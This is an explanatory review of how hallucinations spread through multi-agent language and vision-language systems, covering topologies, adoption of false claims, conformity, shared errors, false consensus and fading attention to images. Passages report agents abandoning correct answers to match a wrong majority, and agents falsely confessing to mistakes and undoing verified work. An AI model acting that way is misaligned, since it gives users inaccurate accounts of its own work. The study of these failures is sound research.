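# How Hallucinations Spread and Grow in Multi-Agent AI Systems, and the Role of Communication Structure

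## Agents, messages and communication structures

In a multi-agent AI system, several language models, or models that read both text and images, work on one task by sending each other messages. Developers build such systems to divide long jobs and to have one model check another's work. When one model produces a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement, the other models receive it as ordinary input and may repeat it or reason from it. How far the hallucination spreads depends partly on the communication structure, meaning which models read which others' output.

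In an invented example, three models prepare a note on a company. The first looks at a bar chart showing revenue of 50 million dollars for 2024 and 60 million for 2025, but misreads the second bar as 80 million. The second takes both figures from the first model's message and calculates growth of 60 percent, when the chart's figures give 20 percent. The third recommends building a second factory because growth is so fast. The second model's arithmetic is right, and the third's business logic may be too, but both rely on the first model's misreading.

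### Agents and their contexts

An agent here is a language or vision-language model with a role, such as analyst or reviewer, that reads messages and writes its own. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent more precisely by four parts: a reasoning policy (usually the language model itself), a set of possible actions such as web searches, a memory, and a function that picks the next action from the history so far. The agent adds each action and its result to the history, and truncates the history when it exceeds the model's limit. A model that criticizes its own drafts still counts as a single agent, because everything happens in one decision loop. Several agents can run on the same model with different instructions.

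The material in front of a model when it writes is its context. It holds the task, any documents or search results, and the messages from other agents. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, puts the last part into a formula. Let yⱼ(t − 1) be what agent j wrote in the previous round. The context that agent i receives from the others in round t is then the union of its neighbors' outputs,

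Cᵢ(t) = ⋃ yⱼ(t − 1), taken over all neighbors j of agent i,

and its next output is yᵢ(t) = fᵢ(x, Cᵢ(t)), where x is the question and fᵢ stands for the model. Agent i's output then enters its own neighbors' contexts one round later. Neither formula has a term for whether a message is true.

Systems differ in how much of an agent's work they pass on. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes MacNet, a framework that passes on only the finished product, such as an answer, a text or a piece of code. Later agents don't see the discussion behind it. This limits the amount of text they have to process. In MacNet's densest structure, the last agent's context grows in proportion to the number of agents if only finished products are passed on, but with the square of that number if whole conversations are. However, leaving out the discussion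 makes errors harder to check, because a later agent may receive the figure of 80 million without the remark "second bar hard to read" that originally accompanied it.

Images enter the context as vision tokens. An encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, each representing a small piece of it, and another module converts these into the format the language model uses for text tokens, the short pieces into which it divides text. The model then processes both kinds of token together through a stack of layers. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model that appears often in the image experiments, has 32 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token draws on every other. The model computes a score s for each token that could be drawn on, converts the scores into weights by dividing exp(s) by the sum of all the exp(s), and mixes information according to those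 weights. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on text leaves less for the image. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Multi-Agent System*, measure the shares of attention that go to vision tokens, instruction tokens, system tokens and the model's own output. Earlier agents' descriptions of the image count as instruction tokens, so attention to them also leaves less for the image itself.

Kim and colleagues name three hoped-for benefits of using several agents despite these complications: splitting up the task, exploring in parallel, and verification. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) adds a fourth, combining different perspectives on the same problem. Whether a team achieves these benefits depends heavily on the task. In financial analysis, Kim and colleagues found that a single agent searched news and filings one after the other and lacked breadth, while a coordinated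 team covered the sources in parallel and raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. In a Minecraft planning test, however, all four team designs scored between 39 and 70 percent below the single agent. The single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns, whereas a team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though neither job needed its own agent.

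Part of the explanation is that a single agent has the whole history in its context, whereas a team has to compress it into messages. This compression also matters for hallucination. In the revenue case, the second model could have caught the misreading only if its context had included the chart itself, not just the message about it.

### Hallucinations and atomic claims

The word hallucination covers two kinds of error. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) separates faithfulness, which is consistency with the supplied source, from factuality, which is truth about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) turned this distinction into a taxonomy, in which factuality errors conflict with facts about the world and faithfulness errors conflict with the instructions or evidence the model received.

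*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the second kind. An article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says the agency rejected it. This summary is both false and unfaithful to the article, but a summary can have one fault without the other. If the article gave the wrong year, a summary that copied it would be false but still faithful. Adding a correct detail from elsewhere would make a summary unfaithful, even if everything in it were true.

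When the input is an image, the image is the evidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, counts descriptions of objects that are not in the image as hallucinations, along with invented attributes, quantities and logical relationships. The misread bar is an error of quantity.

The distinction between factuality and faithfulness errors is harder to apply in a team, because one agent's output is the next agent's evidence. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's evidence as including its instructions, tool outputs, retrieved documents and messages from upstream agents. In the revenue case, if the second model saw only the message, its 60 percent follows from its evidence, so it made a factuality error but not a faithfulness error. If it also saw the chart, the chart contradicted the message, and the model relied on the message,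 which was wrong. A checker that compares each agent's output with that agent's own context could therefore approve every step after the first and still let a false recommendation through.

Below, a hallucination is a claim that is false or not supported by the evidence given to the model. Xie and colleagues use this definition too, but Jamshidi counts a claim only if it is both false and unsupported. A true but unsupported claim is therefore a hallucination in Xie and colleagues' study but not in Jamshidi's.

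An agent's message usually contains many claims. An atomic claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own. "Revenue rose from 50 million dollars in 2024 to 80 million in 2025, a gain of 60 percent" contains three atomic claims: the 2024 figure, which is right, and the 2025 figure and the growth rate, which are wrong. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, hallucination detectors generally split an output into atomic claims, check each against a reference, and combine the results into a score. The survey also warns that a language model used to check the claims may hallucinate too.

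Splitting also lets researchers follow one false claim from agent to agent. Xie and colleagues do this by checking whether each agent adopts the claim, meaning that it asserts the claim or relies on it as a premise, rather than mentioning it only to reject it. The third model in the revenue case adopted the claim even if it never wrote "80 million", because its reasoning about the factory relies on that number.

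### The communication graph

A communication structure, or topology, is easiest to treat as a graph. The agents are its nodes, and a connection runs from agent j to agent i when j's output enters i's context. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why direction matters with a hiring process of three agents: a résumé screener, a human-resources assistant and a hiring manager. The screener sends its output to the other two, which also send theirs to each other. The screener receives nothing from them, so they can neither mislead nor correct it.

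The assistant and the manager form a cycle, a route that leads back to its starting point. A claim by the assistant can return to it in the manager's words, and may then look like independent agreement. Many designs prevent this by using a directed acyclic graph, which has no cycles. Qian and colleagues chose one for MacNet because it prevents information from flowing backward and needs no special rule for breaking loops. The drawback, as *AnyMAC* (2025) points out, is that no agent can be consulted twice. An agent in such a graph also can't receive objections to its errors from the agents it passes them to.

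The graph does not specify when each agent writes, so Chataigner and colleagues add a schedule. In the hiring example, one agent writes per round for five rounds, and the assistant and the manager each get two turns. In their fully connected groups, all the agents write at once, and each reads the others' messages from the previous round.

Density is the share of possible connections that exist. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so six agents have 15 and twelve have 66. These numbers double if each direction counts separately. The hiring example has four of its six possible directed connections, a density of two thirds. Experimenters can vary density. One experiment in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) starts with every agent connected to every other and removes connections at random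 until only a chain remains.

Changing the communication structure can also change the number of agents and the amount of work they do. MacNet places an additional agent, a critic, on every connection to comment on the work that passes through. Six agents in a chain need five critics, while six fully connected agents need fifteen, and the minimum number of exchanges rises from 10 to 30. A comparison of dense and sparse structures in MacNet therefore also compares different amounts of work. The same is true of the image experiments by Yu and colleagues, which build on the same design.

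### Seven structures on six agents

Six agents, numbered 1 to 6, can be connected in several ways. In a linear structure, or chain, agent 1 writes to 2, 2 to 3, and so on to 6. The revenue case was a chain of three. A layered structure might put two agents in each of three layers, with 1 and 2 both sending to 3 and 4, which both send to 5 and 6. No agent reads messages from its own layer. A ring is a chain whose ends are connected, so each agent has exactly two neighbors. In a star, agent 1 is the hub, and the other five exchange messages only with it. In a fully connected structure, or mesh, every pair of agents is connected.

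Random structures come in two versions. Qian and colleagues delete links from a mesh but keep the graph connected. Yu and colleagues let each agent choose the next agent during the run, so some agents may have no route to others.

A scale-free structure has a few hubs with many connections, while most agents have few. The term comes from the study of large networks, where the number of nodes with k connections falls off roughly as a power of k. Jamshidi's experiments use six agents, which is too few to show such a curve, so the label can mean little more there than that the graph has hubs. The example in the table starts with agents 1 and 2 connected and attaches each new agent to two existing agents, mostly to the hubs.

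The table counts connected pairs of agents, regardless of direction. Its last column gives the number of steps between the two agents farthest apart, assuming messages can travel both ways.

| Structure | Connected pairs (of 15) | Density | Connections of the busiest agent | Steps between the farthest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (chain) | 5 | 33% | 2 | 5 |
| Star | 5 | 33% | 5 | 2 |
| Ring | 6 | 40% | 2 | 3 |
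| Layered (2–2–2) | 8 | 53% | 4 | 2 |
| Scale-free (example) | 9 | 60% | 5 | 2 |
| Random (mesh with deletions) | 5 to 14 | 33–93% | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Fully connected (mesh) | 15 | 100% | 5 | 1 |

The chain and the star have the same density, but claims spread through them differently. A claim by agent 1 needs five steps to reach the end of the chain, and every agent on the way can question it. In the star, the hub reaches every other agent in one step. Density is therefore only one of the properties that could affect how a false claim spreads, and an experiment that compares a star with a mesh varies several of them at once.

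### Names that mislead

The literature has no common vocabulary for these structures, and similar names can refer to different ones. Yu and colleagues call their densest structure "circular", which their appendix defines as a fully connected mesh. In *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, a "circle" is a closed chain. With six agents, the mesh has 15 connected pairs and the closed chain has 6. Yu and colleagues report the worst snowballing (the growth of a hallucination as later agents build on it) in their "circular" structure. Most readers will picture a ring when they see that name, and would then wrongly attribute the result to a sparse structure.

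Under their definition, every agent can reach every other, but the system runs in the order of a directed acyclic graph, where the last agent cannot reach the first. On a strict reading, the structure connects every pair of agents but lets messages pass in only one direction. The decentralized teams of Kim and colleagues also connect every pair, but messages go both ways.

The meaning of "mesh" is also inconsistent between studies. Qian and colleagues use it to mean fully connected, while Chataigner and colleagues use it for five agents that each receive messages from only three of the other four, and they test a fully connected group separately. Xie and colleagues classify the chain as "layered". Below, "fully connected" means that every pair of agents has a connection, and "ring" means a closed loop in which each agent is connected only to its two neighbors, whatever the original study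 called them.

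## How one agent's unsupported claim becomes a shared belief

The three agents in the revenue case are a reader, an analyst and an adviser. The reader generated the false figure of 80 million dollars and sent it in a message to the analyst, which adopted it. The adviser then reused it in another form, as a claim that growth was fast enough to justify a second factory. In a larger team, the next step might be agreement, where several agents' messages appear to confirm the figure. Lock-in might then follow, where so much work depends on the figure that correcting it alone no longer repairs the result. Some false claims disappear before they reach the last step, and the experiments below differ mainly in which steps they measure.

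Agents make false claims even when no one plants them, and they do so more often with images than with text. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examined frameworks in which several models discuss a medical case. In one of them, ColaCare, agents misread the input in 80 of 3,735 audits of text questions (2 percent) and in 637 of 3,690 audits of image questions (17 percent). The image rate ranged from under 1 percent to 42 percent across models and question sets. An agent's message then enters the next agent's context, usually as plain text, with no indication of how confident the sender was or what it looked at.

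### What counts as adoption

Under Xie and colleagues' definition, an agent adopts a false claim when the claim becomes a commitment or a working premise of its output. In direct entailment, the output logically implies the claim. For example, if the false claim is that a program needs the library version pandas-v2, an agent that writes "the dependency is pandas-v2" has adopted it. In implicit reliance, the agent's conclusion or action would no longer hold if the claim were removed from its context or negated.

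The definition settles two cases that a search for the words "80 million" would get wrong. If the analyst writes "the message gives 80 million, but the bar stands at 60 million", the analyst has rejected the figure and so has not adopted it. The adviser never mentions the figure but has adopted it, because its case for the factory fails if growth was 20 percent instead of 60.

Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose the analyst corrects the revenue figure in a footnote but leaves growth of 60 percent in its table. It has rejected the claim in words but still relies on it. Xie and colleagues don't count explicitly rejected mentions, so a scorer who reads only the footnote would record no adoption, although the next agent will use the growth rate. Or suppose the adviser recommends the factory both because of the growth and because the existing plant is full. The recommendation would stand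 without the false claim, so the test for implicit reliance detects none, even though the claim was one of the adviser's reasons. An agent that only passes the figure on with "according to the reader" fits neither category well.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no measure can miss an agent that only partly adopts a false premise. One of their experiments also uses a much narrower test than the definition. To calibrate their equations for how claims spread, they planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained that exact codeword. This test measures copying, so an agent that quoted the codeword to reject it would count as infected. The codeword is also meaningless, so no agent can rely on it as a premise.

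### Why agents adopt claims they could reject

An agent may adopt a false claim even though it could have recognized the error. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Cheng, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises and found that routine task requests suppressed corrections. "Calculate the growth rate from these figures" is an example of such a request. The models' internal states showed that they had registered the error, but the task drew their attention away from it, and they shifted toward complying with the request.

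Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a more quantitative account. Before a message arrives, the model already gives each possible answer y some probability q(y). After a message e that proposes one answer, the new probabilities follow

p(y | e) ∝ q(y)ʷ · exp φ(y),

where w is the weight the model gives to its own earlier view, and φ is a push that applies only to the proposed answer. A model that updated by the rules of probability would have w = 1. In arithmetic tests on nine models, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

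Suppose, for illustration, that w = 0.5 and a push multiplies the odds by 4. If the model had considered a wrong answer a quarter as likely as the right one, the new odds are (1/4)^0.5 × 4 = 2, so it now prefers the wrong answer by two to one. If it had considered the wrong answer a hundredth as likely, the new odds are (1/100)^0.5 × 4 = 0.4, so it still prefers the right answer. A message is therefore more persuasive when it contains a mistake the receiver was already prone to make. Kawada and Kellis confirmed this pattern in more than ten million trials with twelve models.

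They also asked models to check a proposed answer in one trial and, in another, to solve the problem with that answer supplied. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the proposals they had correctly rejected when checking. Being able to detect an error is evidently not enough if nothing in an agent's task makes it act on the result.

### Snowballing within a single model

The idea that hallucinations snowball comes from research on single models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then an explanation containing at least one false claim. Yet ChatGPT could identify 67 percent of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87 percent. In an invented example, a model answers that 97 is not prime and supports this with "97 = 7 × 13", an equation it would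 reject if asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model commits to an early mistake and then makes more mistakes to justify it.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) traces the effect to associations that models learn in training between pieces of text. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context strengthens the association with a false continuation, much as mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. If this is right, it should matter little whether the model or another agent wrote that text.

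The effect may also grow with model size. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often it follows a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. Part of this reflects the topic, because a model that lacks information about a subject will get one claim after another wrong. When the comparison was limited to answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio ran from 1.08 to 1.71. This limit probably doesn't remove the topic effect entirely. A model might be accurate about a politician's career but not their childhood, and its errors would then cluster in the claims about childhood without one causing the next.

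A single model continuing its own text usually still has the original evidence in its context, whereas a receiving agent may run on another model and may never have seen the chart. A fresh context can help, since the receiver has no earlier answer of its own to stay consistent with. Zhang and colleagues' recognition rates give some support to the hope that one model can check another. However, unlike a single model's continuous answer, messages from several agents can look like the testimony of several witnesses.

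### How a claim changes form

The wording of a false claim has often changed by the time it reaches the end of a chain of agents. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this in a four-agent pipeline that turns company filings into a short report. A Researcher extracts figures, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from the Researcher's output, a Writer turns the results into prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for consistency without seeing the filings.

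In Singh and Pawar's illustration, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3 percent increase. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the text as well reasoned. Singh and Pawar describe the error as passing through four states: raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible. Someone with Boeing's filing can look up the $71.2 billion figure but has to redo a calculation to check the 8.3 percent, and "significant cost headwinds" contains no number to look up.

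To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar took 140 questions from FinanceBench, which covers US company filings, and altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. After each stage, GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to any source, while a simple program compared the numbers with correct ones. In another run, they placed a similar program at each handoff between agents. Their "escape probability" is the share of planted errors that this program missed at a given handoff.

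| Output of | State of the claim | Caught by GPT-4o without sources | Caught by comparing numbers | Escaped the check at the next handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Raw fact | 72.0% | 91.9% | 24.6% |
| Analyst | Derived | 60.4% | 73.1% | 48.3% |
| Writer | Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 89.3% |
| Reviewer | Invisible | 50.9% | 67.1% | no further handoff |

Singh and Pawar treat the escape probabilities as the steps of a Markov process, a model in which the chance of the next step depends only on the current state. Much of the 89.3 percent escape rate at the last check comes from the way they counted. Each rate is a share of all 346 planted errors, even though the program told the next agent to correct whatever it caught. After the Writer finished, only about 85 of the planted figures were still in the text. The last check caught 37 of those, a little under half.

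Multiplying the rates is also misleading. It gives a 10.6 percent chance that an error passes every check, but 80 of the 346 errors, or 23 percent, passed them all. The checks mostly caught the same errors. The one after the Researcher caught 261, and the later two together caught only five others.

The falling detection rates in the middle columns are better evidence that errors become harder to see, but they are also ambiguous. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline without checks, only 65.9 percent of the planted figures were still in the Writer's text, and 60.7 percent were in the final report, so some of the decline in detection may come from figures the agents left out. At least one of the two methods could still detect 244 of the 346 errors at every stage, and both methods missed 82 in the final output. The label "invisible" therefore fits a minority of the errors. A Reviewer with access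 to the filings might have made that minority smaller.

### Why agreement misleads

When several agents state the same figure, a receiver has good reason to trust it more if they arrived at it independently. Suppose the receiver considers the claim that revenue reached 80 million as likely to be true as false. It then gets a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by this factor of 3, called the report's likelihood ratio, raises them from 1:1 to 3:1, or a probability of 75 percent. Two more independent reports of the same quality raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:1, or about 96 percent.

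If the other two reports are copies of the first, they would have arrived whether the first was right or wrong, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 75 percent. A receiver that treats the copies as independent will instead put the probability at 96 percent.

Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Two agents that separately read the same blurry chart are both affected by the blur, but can still make different mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide when each is right 65 percent of the time. With even prior odds, three agreeing reports that are fully independent justify a probability of about 86 percent that the claim is true. If the three come from one source and the correlation between their errors is 0.6, they count for only 1.27 independent reports and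 justify a probability of 69 percent, compared with 65 percent for a single report.

Current models differ in whether they make this mistake. Shao and colleagues gave four of them 2,976 small problems, each with six reports from two sources. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol appear to have weighed independent reports almost perfectly, because telling them to count each source only once worsened their answers by just the amount expected from the loss of evidence. The same instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the reports were pure copies, which suggests it had been giving the copies too much weight. But the prompts stated which reports shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other, whereas an agent that receives "revenue was 80 million" from three others usually has no record of which of them looked at the chart.

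### Conformity to a wrong majority

Agents can also reach agreement by abandoning correct answers to match the others. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions. The models then saw short answers from six simulated peers and answered again. When three peers were right and the other three each chose a different wrong answer, the models abandoned 15.6 percent of their correct answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9 percent. Six correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

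Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but they point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons. The design also favors their conclusion because the right answer already had the most votes in the mixed group, so moving to six correct peers is a smaller change than moving to six peers who share one wrong answer. The results also varied widely between models. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 percent of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4 percent.

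In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found much less conformity in twelve open models on nine tasks. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it in 13.3 percent of trials. The rate rose to 16.7 percent if the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent if they belonged to another. Some of these groups were arbitrary, such as "Blue" and "Green". Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the original 13.3 percent rate to 6.7 percent.

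One correct peer did not reliably keep models from conforming to a wrong majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, a single ally reduced conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, models facing a wrong majority from their own group conformed 16.4 percent of the time when the correct peer also came from that group, and 21.4 percent when it came from the other group. An agent that is right may therefore fail to stop a false claim because it is outnumbered. Both studies used scripted peers and observed a single receiver, so they show how strong the pressure on one agent can be, but not how a real group would develop over many rounds.

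### Errors that models share

Two agents can agree on a false claim without exchanging a message. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent by chance. On the other, the rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

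For a team, this reduces the value of every additional opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that value with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they judged how one sentence relates to another, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same individual quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

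Choosing models from different families is a natural response, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

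If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. Gorbett and colleagues tested classifiers that read the internal activations of 15 open models, and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. In the 20 percent example, these correlations would raise the rate of shared errors from 4 percent to 9.8 percent within families and 8.2 percent across them. The measured rates of false agreement were 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The models' accuracy mattered more than their family.

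Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2 percent), about two and a half times the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those 17 problems, though the models may have given different wrong answers, which an observer would have seen as disagreement.

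Shared errors also make communication riskier. According to Kawada and Kellis, a false claim persuades a receiver most when it matches the receiver's own typical mistakes. Agents that run on the same or similar models will often send each other mistakes of this kind.

### False consensus and late correction

These processes can end in a state that Xie and colleagues call false consensus. They write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i adopts the false claim in round t, and average it over all n agents:

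S(t) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(t).

The team has reached false consensus when S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of consecutive rounds. The duration requirement excludes brief majorities that later messages break up. Agents don't have to declare agreement, because implicitly relying on the claim also counts. For example, six agents could reach false consensus on the revenue figure while discussing only where to build the factory.

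Xie and colleagues estimate the probabilities in this definition from repeated runs, so an S(t) of 0.6 could mean that 60 percent of the agents adopted the claim in every run, or that all of them adopted it in 60 percent of the runs and none did in the others. A typical failure involves the whole team only in the second case. The definition is also hard to apply to a chain where each agent writes only once, because it's unclear what it would mean for a belief to last several rounds. For a chain, it makes more sense to ask whether the final output relies on the claim.

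Once a team has reached this state, the claim is harder to correct because later work depends on it. Early on, someone can fix the error by replacing 80 million with 60 million. After the adviser has written its recommendation, someone must also change the growth rate, the case for the factory and perhaps a construction budget. An agent that receives only the corrected revenue figure sees one message that contradicts several consistent documents. Xie and colleagues call this growing resistance to correction "consensus inertia".

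Their data support only part of this argument. They intervened in a team with software-development roles at step 2, 4 or 6, and counted the "polluted rounds", a measure of how much erroneous context the team had produced before the intervention. The counts were 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9, respectively. Some increase is almost inevitable, since a later intervention gives the team more time to write erroneous text. The counts show how much material a correction would have to overcome, but not whether any correction failed or would have worked better earlier. They also changed the target of the intervention, which was the architect at steps 2 and 6 but the quality engineer at step 4. A direct test would introduce the same correction at different times and count how many agents still relied on the false claim afterward.

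Singh and Pawar show that a correction can get lost even when no agent argues against it. Their program caught 266 planted errors and told the next agent the right value each time. In 87 of these cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the agent did not pass on the right one, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar did not test whether the loss grows with delay.

Agents can also be too willing to accept correction. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) documents agents that, when falsely accused of a mistake, confess to it and undo work they had already verified. They seem to have trouble telling sound objections from unsound ones. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent could reverse verified work cut the severity of false confessions by about 57 percent.

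## Why later vision-language agents rely less on the image

An agent that looked at the chart again could have corrected the revenue figure. Some systems for image tasks allow this by giving every agent the original image along with the earlier agents' messages. Yu and colleagues argue that later agents still rely less and less on the image, which causes visual hallucinations to snowball.

In their account, one agent first misreads the image. It then passes on a text description, which leaves out most of the image. A description of a street might mention a car and two pedestrians but not the streetlight behind them, and it might state a vague impression as a fact. The next agent has both the image and this description, and treats the description as strong evidence. A false statement can therefore survive even though the image contradicts it, and every agent that repeats it adds more text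 supporting it. If this is right, making each agent better at reading images will not be enough to stop the spread.

### Attention over twenty turns

To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues measured how much of the model's attention goes to the image at each agent turn. They used LLaVA-NeXT-7B on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" In each layer, they averaged the attention weights over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, and added up the weights on vision tokens.

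The average share fell from 0.165 at the start to 0.099 at turn 10 and 0.063 at turn 20, a total drop of 62 percent. Yu and colleagues also report drops of 21 percent for the first layer, 60 percent for the middle layer and 30 percent for the last. These must be figures for selected layers, since the average over the whole model can't fall by more than every layer does.

Attention to instruction tokens, which include the earlier agents' messages, rose as attention to the image fell. Attention to system and output tokens barely changed. At the first turn, attention to the image peaked clearly in the middle layers, where models are thought to combine visual and textual information. By turn 20, this peak had almost disappeared. Yu and colleagues report consistent results across six vision-language models.

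Without a remedy, the teams' performance also began to fall at about five turns, and after twenty turns it was worse than a single agent's. The timing fits this explanation, but many other things change over twenty turns too.

### Vision tokens with a single peak

When a question is about a dog, most of the image is irrelevant, so an average over all vision tokens can hide what happens to the few that matter. Yu and colleagues therefore sorted the tokens by how the attention they receive changes from layer to layer. Some receive little attention throughout, some receive steadily more, and others receive steadily less. A small group receives a burst of attention in the middle layers and little before or after. Yu and colleagues call these tokens "unimodal" because their attention peaks once. In the sample images, these tokens mostly covered the object that the question was about.

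Unimodal tokens fell from 1.22 percent of all vision tokens at the first turn to 0.10 percent at turn 20. These percentages depend on how pronounced a peak must be for a token to count as unimodal. In a separate test, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the share of selected tokens from 17.6 to 0.2 percent. A fixed threshold might also exaggerate the decline. If attention to the whole image weakens, fewer tokens may reach the threshold even when the same parts of the image still stand out.

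Yu and colleagues then tested how much these tokens matter by removing them in certain layers. They did this by setting the tokens' hidden states, the vectors a model passes from one layer to the next, to zero, which kept the input length the same. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 85.2 with all its vision tokens. The table gives its scores after removals in the middle layers.

| Type of vision token | Score with a quarter removed | Score with all removed |
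|---|---|---|
| Little attention throughout | 84.3 | 78.3 |
| Random selection | 78.9 | 59.0 |
| Rising attention | 79.4 | 52.3 |
| Falling attention | 78.3 | 52.9 |
| Single peak (unimodal) | 52.9 | 25.3 |

Removing a quarter of the unimodal tokens lowered the score by 32.3 points, compared with 6.3 for random tokens. The random selection matched the average size of the other four groups, so it probably contained more tokens than the unimodal group, which makes the difference more impressive. The shallow and deep layers showed no such contrast. Removing a quarter of any group lowered the score by at least 30 points in the shallow layers and by less than 2 in the deep layers.

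The score of 25.3 is oddly low, however, because a model that answered the yes-or-no questions at random would get about half of them right. Zeroing the tokens must have done something besides hiding the object. It may have caused answers that were neither yes nor no. Yu and colleagues also made a large effect likely by choosing tokens whose attention peaked in the middle layers and then removing them from those same layers. A stricter comparison would remove other tokens that receive just as much attention.

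Even at face value, the experiment shows only that a model needs these tokens to use the image, not that their decline causes snowballing. A model could describe an image wrongly even with these tokens intact. The decline could be a by-product of longer text, or it could happen because the model has already accepted a claim from the text.

### How longer text dilutes attention

In Yu and colleagues' design, the context grows in proportion to the number of turns, so the text at turn 20 is longer than at turn 1, and the errors it may contain also differ. Because attention weights add up to 1, more text can draw attention away from the image even if the text is all true.

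Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, derived how fast this should happen. In the sum of all the exp(s) by which a model divides to get its attention weights, let Z_V be the part that comes from vision tokens and Z_T the part that comes from text. The image's share of attention is then

Ω = Z_V / (Z_V + Z_T).

The number of vision tokens is fixed, so Z_V can't exceed some ceiling β. If text tokens contribute at least μ each on average, t of them contribute at least μt, and therefore

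Ω ≤ β / (β + μt).

Once the text is long, doubling its length roughly halves this upper limit. Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by asking Qwen3-VL-8B to describe photographs in extreme detail, as if to a painter who couldn't see them. Attention to the image fell about as predicted. The ratio of text attention to image attention grew linearly at first, then leveled off at nearly 100 to 1. They tested only one model and did not plant a false claim.

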